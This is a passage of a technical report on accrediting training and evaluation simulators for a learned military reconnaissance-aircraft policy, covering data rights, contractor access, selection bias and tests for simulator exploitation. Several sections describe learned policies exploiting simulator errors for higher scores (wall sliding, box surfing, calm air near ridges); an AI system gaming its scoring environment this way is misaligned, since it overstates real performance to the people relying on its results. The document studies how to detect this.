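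Two simulators can be separate in their code, their data and the people who built them, and a programme should look at each.

Separate code helps even when the simulators share some of it. The two detailed simulators that Truong and colleagues used relied on the same physics engine, yet moving policies between them still exposed overfitting. It would not have revealed a fault in the shared engine.

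Separate data are harder to get, because the department deliberately centralises some of them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads its modelling of terrain, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on foreign forces. Simulators from two companies may therefore contain the same hills and the same enemy radar. If the real radar's range is 10% longer than the intelligence estimate, both simulators will have the same error, as will any others that use the estimate. The programme can list these shared inputs and vary them in the evaluation runs to see how much the results change.

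It matters who builds the evaluation simulation, because a team that left turbulence out of the training simulation will probably leave it out again. The Department of Defense's September guidebook recommends "independent, government-owned simulation capabilities" to keep evaluation separate from the developer's goals. In earlier guidance, DOT&E also expected the operational test agency to make its own assessment before accrediting a simulation for its tests. The February guidebook, however, calls for testers and developers to collaborate closely as the simulation and the system are developed together. Independence and collaboration are compatible if the teams share the aircraft's actual software, its interfaces and failure reports, but keep their models of the world separate.

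Repeated scoring can also weaken the separation between training and evaluation. If the contractor submits 50 candidate policies to the evaluation simulator and delivers the one with the best score, that simulator has become part of the selection process and is no longer independent of the policy. The test agency should limit how many versions it will score.

### Two statements for the reconnaissance aircraft

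These two statements cover the manoeuvre policy. The renderer used to train the detector would need its own pair. All the numbers in the statements are invented. The first statement below is for training.

> The contractor will use the training simulator to develop a policy that photographs vehicles in hilly country while avoiding radar coverage, and to choose which trained versions go forward to testing. It will run about 500,000 flights of 20 minutes and randomise wind, turbulence, thrust, sensor delay and radar positions. The outputs are trained policies and a ranking of them. Nobody may cite scores from this simulator as evidence of how the aircraft performs. The simulator is acceptable for this use if (1) it includes every hazard on a list written by test pilots and a meteorologist who did not work on the simulator; (2) the range of each randomised setting contains every value that engineers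 have measured in flight, and extends at least 25% beyond the largest; (3) any known error in how it models a hazard makes that hazard more dangerous than the real one; (4) over ten live flights, the policy's average score is no more than 10 points below its score in matching simulated flights; and (5) the contractor logs every change. Changes within the approved ranges need no new accreditation.

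The second is for evaluation.

> The operational test agency will use the evaluation simulator to estimate how often the aircraft, with its learned components frozen, completes its mission against air defences that no test range can reproduce. The estimate will support the decision to buy and field the aircraft. The agency will run the actual flight software through 5,000 missions, with weather and terrain in the proportions it expects in service, and report a success rate and a loss rate, each with an uncertainty interval. Nobody may use this simulator to train, tune or choose a policy. The simulator is acceptable for this use if it meets five conditions. First, using 40 live flights, analysts can rule out, with 95% confidence in each direction, an error of more than 15 percentage points in the simulated success rate. Second, simulated and live clearance from terrain differ by less than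 10 metres on average, and simulated radar warnings arrive within 0.05 seconds of real ones. Third, a team that did not work on the training simulator built the flight and wind models, and the record lists every input the two simulators share. Fourth, the agency has varied each shared input across its plausible range and reports the effect on both rates. Fifth, the agency has live data for flight within 100 metres of a ridge or, until it does, counts any run that goes closer as unresolved.

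A simulator with turbulence 50% stronger than in reality would meet the training criteria if the policy still did well in the live flights. It would probably fail the evaluation criteria because the simulated aircraft would crash too often. The fourth training criterion guards against a policy that, after training with exaggerated hazards, avoids risk so much that it takes no photographs.

Forty flights can't support an allowance much smaller than the 15 points in the evaluation statement. If the real aircraft succeeds on 32 of them, the simulated success rate has to be within about 5 points of 80% before analysts can rule out a 15-point error. The small number of flights is also why the second criterion uses clearance and timing, which testers can measure many times on every flight.

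A company that trained its policy before any contract existed may be unable or unwilling to meet the training criteria. The department can still test that policy, but it will not know which hazards the training included or which errors its own simulator shares with the company's. To compensate, the test agency would have to conduct more live flights or accredit its simulator for a narrower range of missions.

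## Getting access to a contractor's simulator and its evidence

Most of the criteria in the reconnaissance aircraft's two statements depend on information that only the contractor has. For example, the ranges of the training simulator's randomised settings are stored in a configuration file on the contractor's computers. An accreditor will see the file only if the contract requires the contractor to share it, so the programme has to work out what information it needs before it signs the contract.

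### What an accreditor needs

- An executable copy of the simulator lets testers choose their own conditions and compare the results with live flights. They can put the simulated aircraft 20 metres from a ridge in a strong wind and see whether it shakes.
- Source code, or a description detailed enough to rebuild the models, lets reviewers check the program against its specification and look for things it leaves out. A meteorologist who reads the wind model will notice the missing turbulence without having to guess where to fly.
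- The version history ties each result to one version of the simulator. A validation report from March is weak evidence about a program that engineers changed in May.
- The data used to fit the simulator show whether a validation was independent. Analysts can't keep fitting data out of a validation without knowing which flights the engineers used. Learned parts of a simulator make this more important.
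- Training logs record the settings, the reward function and the scores over time. They show how often the policy met each hazard, and how many candidates the contractor trained before it picked one.
- The contractor's own validation reports, including the comparisons that went badly, show where the company already knows the simulator is wrong. Testers can then spend their live flights elsewhere.

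### What the manuals ask for

Because Department of Defense manuals don't bind contractors, both manuals of December 2024 tell the operational test agency to work with the programme manager on contract terms.

Department of Defense Manual 5000.102 calls for contracts that give the government access to the simulation tools, results and validation reports critical to operational or live-fire testing. The contractor should also deliver data from its own tests, make its experts available, support the government's validation work, for example by lending laboratories and simulators, and help improve the simulation as new test data arrive. Under the manual, the early test strategy should shape the request for proposals, which is sensible because companies have the most reason to agree to such terms while they are still competing for the contract.

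Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 covers more of the development process. It lists access to the developer's computing environment, training and validation datasets, models with their trained parameters, and training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's own performance results. It also lists software emulations and interface control documents, which specify the messages that components exchange.

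Neither manual clearly covers the simulator used to train the manoeuvre policy, so a programme manager requesting access to it has no rule to cite.

According to the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook, the most faithful simulations run the system's actual software in real time, which the government can do only if it has bought the rights to that software and keeps people who know how to use it. The guidebook also cites an earlier Government Accountability Office finding that there was no AI-specific guidance for buying major systems with embedded AI. Test staff therefore have to explain the value of each piece of information to contracting officers.

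### Who paid for the simulator

The contract determines what the contractor delivers, and who paid for its development generally determines how the government may use it. Since 1 February 2026, contracting officers have had to follow the Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. The wording may still change, because the department plans to seek public comment on its revised defence purchasing rules, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026).

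If the government paid for all of the development, it gets unlimited rights and can use the software for anything or give it to anyone. If the company and the government both paid, the government gets "government purpose rights", which let it use the software freely within government and share it outside only for government work. These rights normally last five years and then become unlimited. If the company paid for everything, the government gets only "restricted rights". Development costs that a company charges to its general overheads count as private funding.

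Under the rules, agencies should make this judgement for the smallest piece of software they can practicably separate, so one simulator can come with several kinds of rights. Suppose the aircraft's contractor wrote the flight model with its own money, shared the cost of the simulated radars with the department, and built the renderer entirely under the contract. The department can give the renderer to anyone and the simulated radars to another company for government work. But it has only restricted rights to the flight model, and the simulator can't fly the aircraft without it, so in practice those rights limit the whole simulator.

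Under restricted rights, the government may run a program on only one computer at a time unless the contract allows more. If the simulator runs in real time, the 5,000 runs for record, at 20 minutes each, would take 69 days. Repeating them with a longer enemy radar range would take another 69. If the contract allowed 100 computers, each set of runs would take less than a day.

Asking for a written description of the model doesn't avoid these limits, because the rules treat algorithms, formulae and design details as software if they would allow someone to recreate the program. The government gets unlimited rights in any documentation the contract requires, including user's manuals, but a reader probably won't learn from a manual that the wind model lacks turbulence.

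Validation results are much easier to obtain. The government has unlimited rights in studies, analyses and test data that a contractor produces under a contract, provided the contract specified that work. A programme can therefore pay the contractor to compare its private flight model with, say, 40 live flights. The programme can show the results to anyone, while the flight model stays restricted.

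A programme needs a copy of the simulator as well as the right to use it. If the contract does not list the simulator among what the contractor must deliver, the programme may pay for all of the simulator's development and still be unable to run it.

The Department of War doesn't let contracting officers require a company to give up its rights in privately funded software to win a contract. They may consider the effect of restrictions on the software's use when they compare bids, and they may negotiate a special licence. For software the government already has, the rules generally allow such negotiations only when the government needs to disclose the software to outsiders or expects competition to save more than the extra rights cost. Accreditation fits neither case, so the programme should settle how many computers the licence covers before it awards the contract.

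Small companies get more protection. Even when the government pays for all the work under its small-business innovation programme, it must protect the resulting data and software from unauthorised use and disclosure for 20 years, unless the parties agree on another period.

### Commercial terms and other transactions

A simulator that a company also licenses to airlines may count as commercial software. The department generally buys commercial software under the seller's ordinary licence, which rarely includes source code or the data used to fit the simulator. Accreditors will probably meet these licences more often. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 creates officials to lead whole portfolios of programmes and directs them to prioritise commercial products, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

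Congress allows other-transaction agreements for research and prototypes, and they are more flexible because most procurement regulations don't apply to them. The standard funding categories don't apply automatically, so the parties negotiate the rights from scratch. Depending on how well it prepares, a programme can end up with better access than the standard rules would give it, or with none. The risk of getting none is highest when a company arrives with a finished policy, since the agreement may cover only the aircraft and the demonstration flights.

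### What Congress has changed

In 2025, Congress came close to passing a bipartisan "right to repair" proposal that would have made companies hand over the technical data troops need to repair their own equipment. Morgan Lewis' *Defense Funding and Policies Set for Next Year* (2025) reports that the final act omitted it and instead included section 805, which orders a digital system for managing technical data. Holland & Knight (2025) describes this as a compromise that creates an inventory of weapon-system data. Section 805 may do little for accreditors, because the procurement rules exclude software from their definition of technical data, and a simulator is mostly software.

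Section 1832 of the same act is more useful to test agencies. According to War on the Rocks, it strengthens the definition of a modular open system, which must now offer non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces. A test agency can connect its own simulator to such an interface without the contractor's help.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed going further in a fiscal year 2027 bill that would make contractors justify any restrictions on technical data. Defense Daily reports that government purpose rights would become the default and that the provision covers software as well as data. But it applies only to what companies deliver under contracts for noncommercial products, so it would not help a programme that did not ask for the simulator or that bought it as a commercial product.

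### Why contractors refuse

Contractors have good commercial reasons to refuse access, apart from any wish to hide faults. A company that built a simulator with its own money competes partly on its quality, and a rival with a copy could train a competing policy for little more than the cost of the computing. Government purpose rights explicitly cover competitive procurement, so a company that accepts even partial government funding may later find a competitor using its software. Opponents of the right-to-repair proposal similarly argued that forced disclosure would discourage innovation and endanger trade secrets.

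This is a strong reason to withhold the source code of a privately funded training simulator, especially if the test agency has its own evaluation simulator. The case is weak for validation reports, version numbers or a list of simulated hazards, because a rival would learn very little from them about how to build anything. The rules also reduce the risk of leaks, since the government's support contractors must not be affiliated with a direct competitor of the company, and anyone outside government who receives restricted software must accept limits on its use and disclosure.

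The guidebook suggests that a programme might ask for bids at several levels of access, with test staff estimating what each level would save. Suppose (with invented prices) that a company offers the aircraft for $40 million with query access to the simulator, or for $46 million with full delivery. If the test agency would need 60 more live flights to make up for the missing evidence, at $150,000 each, the $40 million bid would cost $49 million in total.

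### Five ways to get access

| Arrangement | What the accreditor gets | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full delivery | The simulator, its code and its records, on government computers | The highest price, plus staff to run and maintain it |
| Query interface | Outputs for conditions the accreditor submits | No view of the code, the fitting data or the training |
| Supervised runs at the contractor's site | Runs on the contractor's equipment with its engineers present | Few runs, on the contractor's schedule |
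| Escrow | A neutral party holds a copy and releases it under agreed conditions | No evidence until the release |
| Government-owned simulator with standard interfaces | An evaluation that doesn't depend on the contractor's simulator | The cost of building and validating it |

Full delivery provides the most evidence, but the delivered copy starts to go out of date once the contractor changes its own, so the contract has to cover later releases too. Supervised runs suit questions that need a person to answer them, such as why engineers chose a particular sensor delay, and the contractor may let reviewers read code on a screen that it would never let them take away. Escrow mainly protects the programme if the contractor collapses or a dispute arises later. It doesn't help with the first accreditation unless the neutral party confirms that the stored copy reproduces the contractor's reported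 results.

A query interface is inexpensive and protects the company's secrets, but it can expose government secrets. If the contractor hosts it, the contractor's computers receive every condition that testers try. For instance, rendering the detector's independent test set there would give the developer that test set. The interface should therefore run on a government computer, or a neutral party should host it.

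The clearest example of the government-owned option is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force buys the aircraft and the software that flies the mission separately, and a government-owned interface standard connects them. The Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes a test in which Anduril's prototype switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own in mid-flight. Software from Shield AI and Collins has flown on both Anduril's and General Atomics' prototypes. The Air Force has made the standard public as a common baseline for developing and testing autonomy.

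A test agency that built one simulator to this standard could run every vendor's software in it, without needing any vendor's simulator. But the standard governs only the messages between the software and the aircraft, so a simulator can comply with it and still leave out turbulence. The Air Force's overview also sets no terms for access to the simulators in which vendors train their software.

Buying the aircraft and mission software separately also creates extra work for accreditors. Two prototypes and two software packages make four combinations, and a policy may have been trained on a flight model of only one of the aircraft. The mission software is separate from the aircraft's safety-critical flight software, so a simulation that runs the real code needs rights to software from two companies.

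### What query access alone can support

If the reconnaissance aircraft's contractor agrees only to a query interface, the operational test agency can still compare simulated success rates with those of the 40 live flights, which requires only outputs. If the interface returns flight paths and the time of each radar warning, testers can also check terrain clearance and timing. They can discover the missing turbulence by flying the simulated aircraft along a ridge in a strong wind and plotting its vertical acceleration. They could not detect it through an interface that returned only a mission score.

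Much of the same approach works for a training simulator. If the interface lets testers draw random starting conditions from the contractor's training settings, they can get a fairly good idea from a thousand draws of how strong the simulated winds got.

Testers can't tell from a simulator's outputs whether the engineers kept the validation flights out of the fitting data, or whether the team that built the evaluation simulator also worked on the training one. They would have to take these points on trust, though the agency can ask for signed statements. To catch unannounced changes, the agency can submit the same queries with the same random seeds each time and compare the outputs. Rare faults are harder to find from outputs than from code. If a fault appears in one simulated flight in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that none of 1,000 random flights will show it.

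On this evidence, the agency could reasonably accredit the queried version for use in conditions like those of the live flights, if the simulated success rate meets the 15-point criterion there. It would have little basis for accrediting it beyond those conditions. To extrapolate from physical law, analysts would need to know which laws the program contains, and the contractor hasn't disclosed them.

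## How learning systems exploit simulator errors, and how to detect it

Any flight simulator contains many small errors, most of which never matter. But a learned policy can make a few of them matter a great deal, because training steers it towards errors that raise its score. Once a test agency has access to the contractor's simulator, it has to find those errors.

### Why training finds the errors that help

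Training drew the invented aircraft's policy towards ridges because the simulator leaves out the turbulence there. Training also steers a policy away from errors that lower its score. Suppose the simulator makes the air over lakes twice as rough as it really is. Early flights over lakes then score worse than they should, so the algorithm produces fewer of them. By the end of training, the policy often flies beside ridges and rarely over lakes. The two errors might cancel out in an average over all the simulated air, but the finished policy encounters almost only the error that raises its score.

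The lake error costs some performance, since the policy takes detours it doesn't need. The ridge error can cost the aircraft.

*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study that trained a controller for a robotic fish, suggests that a low-fidelity simulator is valid only for a limited range of motions, roughly those used to fit it. A policy has no information about where that range ends, and any behaviour the simulator can't penalise is "free reward". When the study's policy could command the simulated motor directly, it produced a rapid oscillation that the real motor doesn't reproduce. The researchers never ran that policy on the real fish, and they accept that their experiments don't prove the general claim.

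### Choosing the best of 100 policies

A contractor usually trains many policies, with different rewards or random starting points, and delivers the one with the best score. This choice introduces a bias even if no training run has found a simulator error to exploit.

Suppose that 100 policies would each complete 60% of real missions, so there is nothing to choose between them. The simulator gets each success rate slightly wrong. Its errors are independent, equally likely to be high or low, and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the best-looking policy is

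0.60 + 2.51 × 0.05 ≈ 0.725.

The contractor then reports, in good faith, a 72.5% success rate for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time. The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates, as the expected best score rises from about 68% with 10 candidates to about 76% with 1,000.

Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing among them also improves real performance. If the true success rates also vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner can be expected to score about 0.78 in simulation and have a true rate of about 0.69. The contractor gains about 9 percentage points of real performance over the average candidate but overstates the winner's success rate by about another 9.

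Running more simulated flights doesn't help, because these errors are systematic and the winner will score 0.725 every time. Live flights help, but 40 of them would reveal a shortfall of 12.5 points only about half the time, at a 5% false-alarm rate. A second simulator is more useful if its errors are independent of the first one's, because the winner's expected score there is 0.60. If the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected score is 0.66 and half of the exaggeration remains.

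### Robots that slid along walls

In the best-measured case, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, trained nine policies in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point. They scanned a real room with cardboard obstacles in it, then ran every policy both in the room and in its simulated copy. Half of the 810 runs were on the real robot, and those took about 40 hours. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

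Part of the reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it touched them, while the real robot stops. Some policies had learned to drive into walls and slide round corners, and the simulator measured each slide as a straight line, even where that line passed through the wall.

Kadian and colleagues then tuned the test simulator without changing the policies. They tried 11 levels of simulated motor noise, each with sliding on and off, and the best combination was no sliding and no noise. The correlation for success rose to 0.844. On a second score, which also rewards short paths, the number of policy pairs ranked differently in simulation and reality fell from nine to five out of 36. The selection effect probably inflated these gains somewhat, because the researchers picked the best of 22 combinations using the real results of the same nine policies in the same room. They ran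 no new trials on the robot to check for this.

They also write that policies which rely on sliding fail disastrously on a real robot, but their own results are milder. On the second score, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. The two groups also trained with different amounts of motor noise, so this isn't a clean comparison. The effect on prediction is clearer. The original simulator overstated the first group's scores by about 0.16 and the second group's by about 0.08. So a policy that exploits a simulator can still be a good policy, but its simulated score isn't reliable.

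The artifact persisted after its discovery. *Out of the Box* (2021) reports that a second group's simulated agents also exploited it. According to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), sliding was still Habitat's default setting, and one published project was still training and testing with it on.

### Exploits that take a long time to appear

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents that learned to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last new strategy, but after about 380 million games the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the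 rules let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and move them both.

The fault was in the rule for how agents move, which the designers wrote, so checking the physics engine would not have found it. Inspecting the agents after 200 million games would not have found it either. An agency that clears a simulator using a policy from early in training can't assume that a policy trained for longer will behave as well.

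*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which the simulators are neural networks that predict how a four-legged robot will move. Policies trained in three of Singh's simulators earned between 3.79 and 5.13 in simulated reward, and a policy trained in an earlier published simulator earned 2.07. Singh then ran the policies in a conventional physics model. The published simulator's policy fell in 10% of episodes, and the other three fell in every episode. Singh's simulators were trained on 200 seconds of walking with no falls, so they almost never predicted one. Singh used no real robot, so the results are evidence only about transfer between simulators.

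*The Open Ant* (2026) reports a behaviour that earned high rewards in simulation but could not be reproduced on the physical robot. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), a study of simulated hinges and drawers, learning agents completed tasks even when the physics was implausible, so successful training is not evidence that the physics is right.

### Aircraft

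There is less public evidence about aircraft. In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software from eight teams fought simulated dogfights and the winner then fought an F-16 pilot. The teams trained and competed in the same environment, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built around JSBSim, an open-source flight model (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Heron Systems' reinforcement-learning policy won the first four rounds against the pilot.

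Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, told reporters that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers", according to Fortune (2020). The Next Web quotes him as saying that the software could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", though he did not identify one. The Center for Public Integrity points to a possible one. Pilots keep a minimum distance from their targets so that debris doesn't destroy their own engines, while the software had no instinct for self-preservation. If the simulator didn't model debris, flying very close would have carried no penalty.

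DARPA's researchers later flew AI software in a real jet. The programme manager reported "some differences" from the simulated results but no major issues, according to Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets*. The safety pilots on board never had to take control during a September 2023 dogfight against a crewed F-16. The differences were therefore manageable in those conditions, which the team had approached gradually, starting with defensive manoeuvres.

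The point at which simulated flights end can also cause problems. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers sent an uncrewed aircraft against a stationary virtual target six times, and it passed within a few metres of the target three times. Simulated flights had always ended at that point, so the policy had never learned what to do next, and the real aircraft turned hard to get the target back into view. The policy also swung the rudder back and forth heavily, both in simulation and in the air. Comparing simulated with real flights would show no discrepancy in the rudder's movement, but someone still has to check whether its motor can withstand it.

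### Why simulators that suit pilots can still be exploitable

According to *FALCON-S* (2026), the long-established flight simulators JSBSim, FlightGear and X-Plane were designed mainly for pilot training or certification. A contractor may therefore argue that hundreds of experienced pilots have flown its simulator and found it realistic. Their opinion is good evidence about the conditions that pilots fly in but weak evidence about a learned policy, for three reasons.

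Pilots bring habits from real aircraft to the simulator. Few would fly 20 metres from a ridge in a strong wind, so they never notice that the simulated air there is calm. They also can't make a new control input every tenth of a second for 20 minutes, as the policy does.

Training is also more likely than validation to expose a rare fault because it involves far more flights. Suppose a fault appears in one random flight in 10,000. Pilots making 200 validation flights have about a 2% chance of encountering it. In half a million training flights, it will appear about 50 times, and if those flights score well, the learning algorithm will make them common.

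Finally, a simulator may include a feature because it suits people. Wall sliding, for example, makes a simulated robot smoother for a person to steer.

Scripted behaviour has a related weakness, because a script visits much the same situations every time. It can still expose a fault if somebody examines its failures. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, studied RoboTwin, a simulated test for robot arms in which the physics engine sometimes threw a correctly placed can out of its basket. To filter out impossible starting positions, RoboTwin runs a scripted demonstration from each position before scoring a policy on it, and skips the position if the demonstration fails. In one task it skipped 22 positions, and in 16 of them the engine had ejected the can, so the filter was mostly hiding a simulator error.

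### Five tests and what they miss

The agency can test for exploitation by running the frozen policy in a simulator that a different team built. If the ridge-following policy scores 80 in the contractor's simulator and 45 in the agency's, it may be exploiting an error in the contractor's simulator, but there are other possible explanations. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023) warns that many learned air-combat agents fail in environments only slightly different from the one they trained in. The second simulator may also be harder. Testers can separate these explanations to some extent by also running a cautious policy and an ordinary autopilot in both simulators. If all three scores fall by a similar amount, the second simulator is probably harder, while a large drop for the ridge-following policy alone points to something specific about how it flies. The test misses any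 error that both simulators share.

**Changing the suspected artifact.** Testers rerun the same flights with one feature of the simulator altered. Zhou and colleagues' tool records every step of the physics, reproduces an episode exactly, and replays the recorded commands with one setting changed. The physics engine, PhysX, had calculated that the can was about two centimetres inside a basket wall it wasn't touching, and had pushed it out at several metres per second. When the researchers capped the speed at which the engine separates overlapping objects, 18 of 21 failed placements succeeded. The cap changed nothing in 133 episodes without the fault, which is good evidence that it affected only the fault. For the aircraft, testers would add turbulence behind ridges and check that scores fall only on flights that pass close to the ridges.

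This test misses artifacts that nobody suspects. The change may also alter more than the testers intended. When Zhou and colleagues kept the cap on throughout new episodes, one model's success on another task fell from 90% to 50%.

**Comparing rankings.** Testers score several policies in simulation and in reality and see whether the order is the same. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. (The 0.18 and 0.844 that Kadian and colleagues reported are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves and not their order.) For example:

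| Policy (invented) | Simulated score | Real score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge-following | 80 | 45 |
| A | 74 | 71 |
| Cautious | 72 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 67 |
| C | 66 | 60 |

The last four policies are in the same order in both columns, so their rank correlation is 1. Adding the ridge-following policy, which is first in simulation and last in reality, lowers it to 0.

Simulators can do well on this test. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real attempts and found a rank correlation of 0.98. It included fewer real attempts at opening and closing things, and its estimates for those tasks were less certain. Repairing a simulator can also correct a ranking. When Zhou and colleagues compared five models, tests in the original PhysX engine ranked the wrong one first, while tests in the repaired engine produced the same order as tests on a real robot.

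Simulator scores can correlate highly with real results and still be wrong. If the simulator adds 20 points to every policy's score, both kinds of correlation stay the same. The test also needs many real trials. If five policies share 40 live flights, each gets only eight. The measured success rate of a policy that truly succeeds 60% of the time would then have a standard error of 17 points, so the ranking from live flights would be mostly luck. Testers would do better to rank the policies on something they can measure throughout a flight, such as clearance from terrain.

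**Expert review.** Test pilots and engineers examine behaviour that seems odd, which can work well. Five robotics engineers independently reviewed 40 clips that Zhou and colleagues' detector had flagged on one task, along with 20 comparison clips, without knowing where each clip came from. They judged 37 of the flagged clips physically implausible and none of the comparison clips. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags that people checked were correct, so the detector can be used to select clips for experts but can't replace them.

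Experts can't watch 5,000 missions, and they will approve an exploit that looks like ordinary flying. Some faults are too quick to see. The can's ejection took one four-millisecond physics step, which falls between two video frames, so reviewers need the recorded forces and speeds as well as the video. Experts may also object to a good tactic because no pilot would have tried it.

Analysts replay live flights by feeding the recorded commands into the simulator, then compare its predictions with what happened. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers flew a real quadcopter against a simulated opponent in an indoor arena. At every time step, they measured the difference between the simulator's predicted next state and the recorded one.

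Replay covers only the places where the real aircraft flew. If safety rules kept it 150 metres from any ridge, the simulator could replay every flight well and still be wrong closer in. Analysts therefore have to measure errors and weight them by how often the policy visits each situation. Accuracy over short periods can also mislead. Singh adjusted the published simulator in 18 ways to fit new data. All 18 versions predicted the robot's motion one and eight steps ahead better than the original, but 13 produced policies that couldn't walk properly. A more promising check, which Singh treated as secondary, was to take a policy already known to walk and see whether it still walked in each simulator. For the aircraft, analysts could do the same with a policy that has already flown well.

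### What to do about an exploit

The most direct response is to fix the simulator. Zhou and colleagues traced the ejected cans to a fixed threshold in the engine's collision detection, which a later version of PhysX had already reduced. With the smaller threshold, one model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89. They also reran 39 other tasks to check that the fix hadn't broken anything, and successes barely changed, from 721 to 719 out of 780. An agency should ask a contractor for the same kind of check after any repair.

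The policy will still fly 20 metres from ridges after the simulator is repaired, so the contractor has to retrain it. The contractor should also rescore the rejected candidates, because the error may have decided which one won. Retraining can exploit any errors that remain in the repaired simulator, just as the original training could, so the contractor has to run the tests again on the new policy. Domain randomisation helps only with hazards that the simulator already contains.

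If the contractor can't model the hazard, it can limit what the policy can command. The controller for the robotic fish adjusts only a few settings of a fixed swimming motion, so the simulated physics has to be right only for the motions those settings can produce. Similarly, the aircraft's policy could choose waypoints for an ordinary autopilot that always stays 200 metres from terrain, although the aircraft would then lose some of its cover from radar.

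The agency can also leave the region out of the accreditation, for instance by not accrediting the simulator for flight within 100 metres of a ridge. The policy may still go there, so the agency has to decide how to count the runs in which it does. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 runs for record enter the region, and 3,200 of the other 4,000 succeed. Dropping the 1,000 runs gives a success rate of 80%, but this represents all the runs only if the dropped ones are no harder than the rest. Zhou and colleagues found that dropping the affected episodes would have raised one model's success rate from 83.1% to 98.0%, while replaying them with the fault suppressed raised it only to 87.3%.

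Reporting a range is safer. The success rate would be 64% if all 1,000 excluded missions failed and 84% if they all succeeded. If 3,000 missions entered the region and the others succeeded at the same rate, the range would be 32% to 92%. An official can't decide whether to buy an aircraft based on a range that wide, so the agency would need either live flights near ridges or a different policy.

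## Validating the simulator in the states the policy visits

If the operational test agency decides to fly near ridges, it has to choose how many of its live flights to make there. That number depends on where the policy flies, which analysts can measure before the live flights begin.

A state is everything the simulator needs to compute the next step. For the invented aircraft, it includes position, speed, attitude, fuel, the surrounding wind and the positions of the radars. A policy's visited states are the ones it brings about, weighted by how often it does so. If the ridge-following policy flies ten simulated missions of 12,000 decisions each and is within 60 metres of the ground for 72,000 of those 120,000 decisions, 60% of its visited states are in that region. A cautious policy in the same simulator might never fly that low.

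### Evenly spread test points

In its May 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends "space-filling" designs for exploring a deterministic simulator, one that always gives the same output for the same input. These designs spread the runs as evenly as possible over the range of conditions. In a Latin hypercube with ten runs, for example, analysts divide the range of each condition into ten equal slices and put one run in each slice. The department's rule of thumb is at least ten runs per condition varied, so eight conditions need at least 80 runs. For live tests, it recommends older designs that pick a few informative combinations. Neither kind of design depends on how often the system will meet each condition.

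Suppose that the aircraft can fly at any clearance from the ground up to 2,000 metres. The simulator's error in predicting the aircraft's motion is 10% below 60 metres, which is 3% of that range, and 1% everywhere else. Analysts who spread their test points evenly will find an average error of

0.03 × 10% + 0.97 × 1% = 1.27%.

The ridge-following policy spends 60% of its time below 60 metres, so its average error is

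0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 1% = 6.4%.

The simulator's average error is five times as large for this policy as in the evenly spread test. If accreditation required an average error below 2%, the simulator would pass that test but be unfit for this policy.

Even spacing still makes sense for conditions that testers set at the start of a run, such as the wind, the target's location and the radar positions. But the policy determines what happens after that, so all 80 runs could start in very different conditions and end up beside a ridge within a minute.

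The guidebook also describes designs that leave out combinations the system isn't supposed to meet, such as high speed at low altitude when the operating concept rules it out. Leaving them out is reasonable for a crewed aircraft whose pilots follow the concept, but a learned policy may fly fast and low if training rewarded it, unless something physically prevents it. Analysts should check the policy's flight logs for any excluded combinations.

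### How one-step errors add up

A result in reinforcement-learning theory, the simulation lemma, connects the simulator's errors in visited states to the gap between simulated and real scores. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the score is a weighted average of those rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. With S(π) as the simulated score of policy π and R(π) as its real score, the lemma is

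|S(π) − R(π)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × E[ε(s, a)].

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight on later rewards falls. The reward at step t, counting from zero, has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. The one-step error ε(s, a) is the largest difference between any next-step event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real world, given state s and command a. E is the average of ε over the states and commands that the policy produces, with step t again weighted by (1 − γ)γᵗ. The lemma holds whether the average is over the states visited in simulation or those visited in reality.

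The formula is easiest to derive when ε is the same everywhere. A real and a simulated aircraft start in the same state, fly the same policy, and diverge with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, once they diverge, one collects the full reward on every remaining step and the other collects nothing. The expected gap in reward at step t is then at most the chance that they have already diverged, which is at most t × ε. The weighted average of t is γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying it by ε gives the bound.

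With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99. An average one-step error of 0.001 therefore allows a gap of up to 0.099, or almost 10 points on a 100-point scale.

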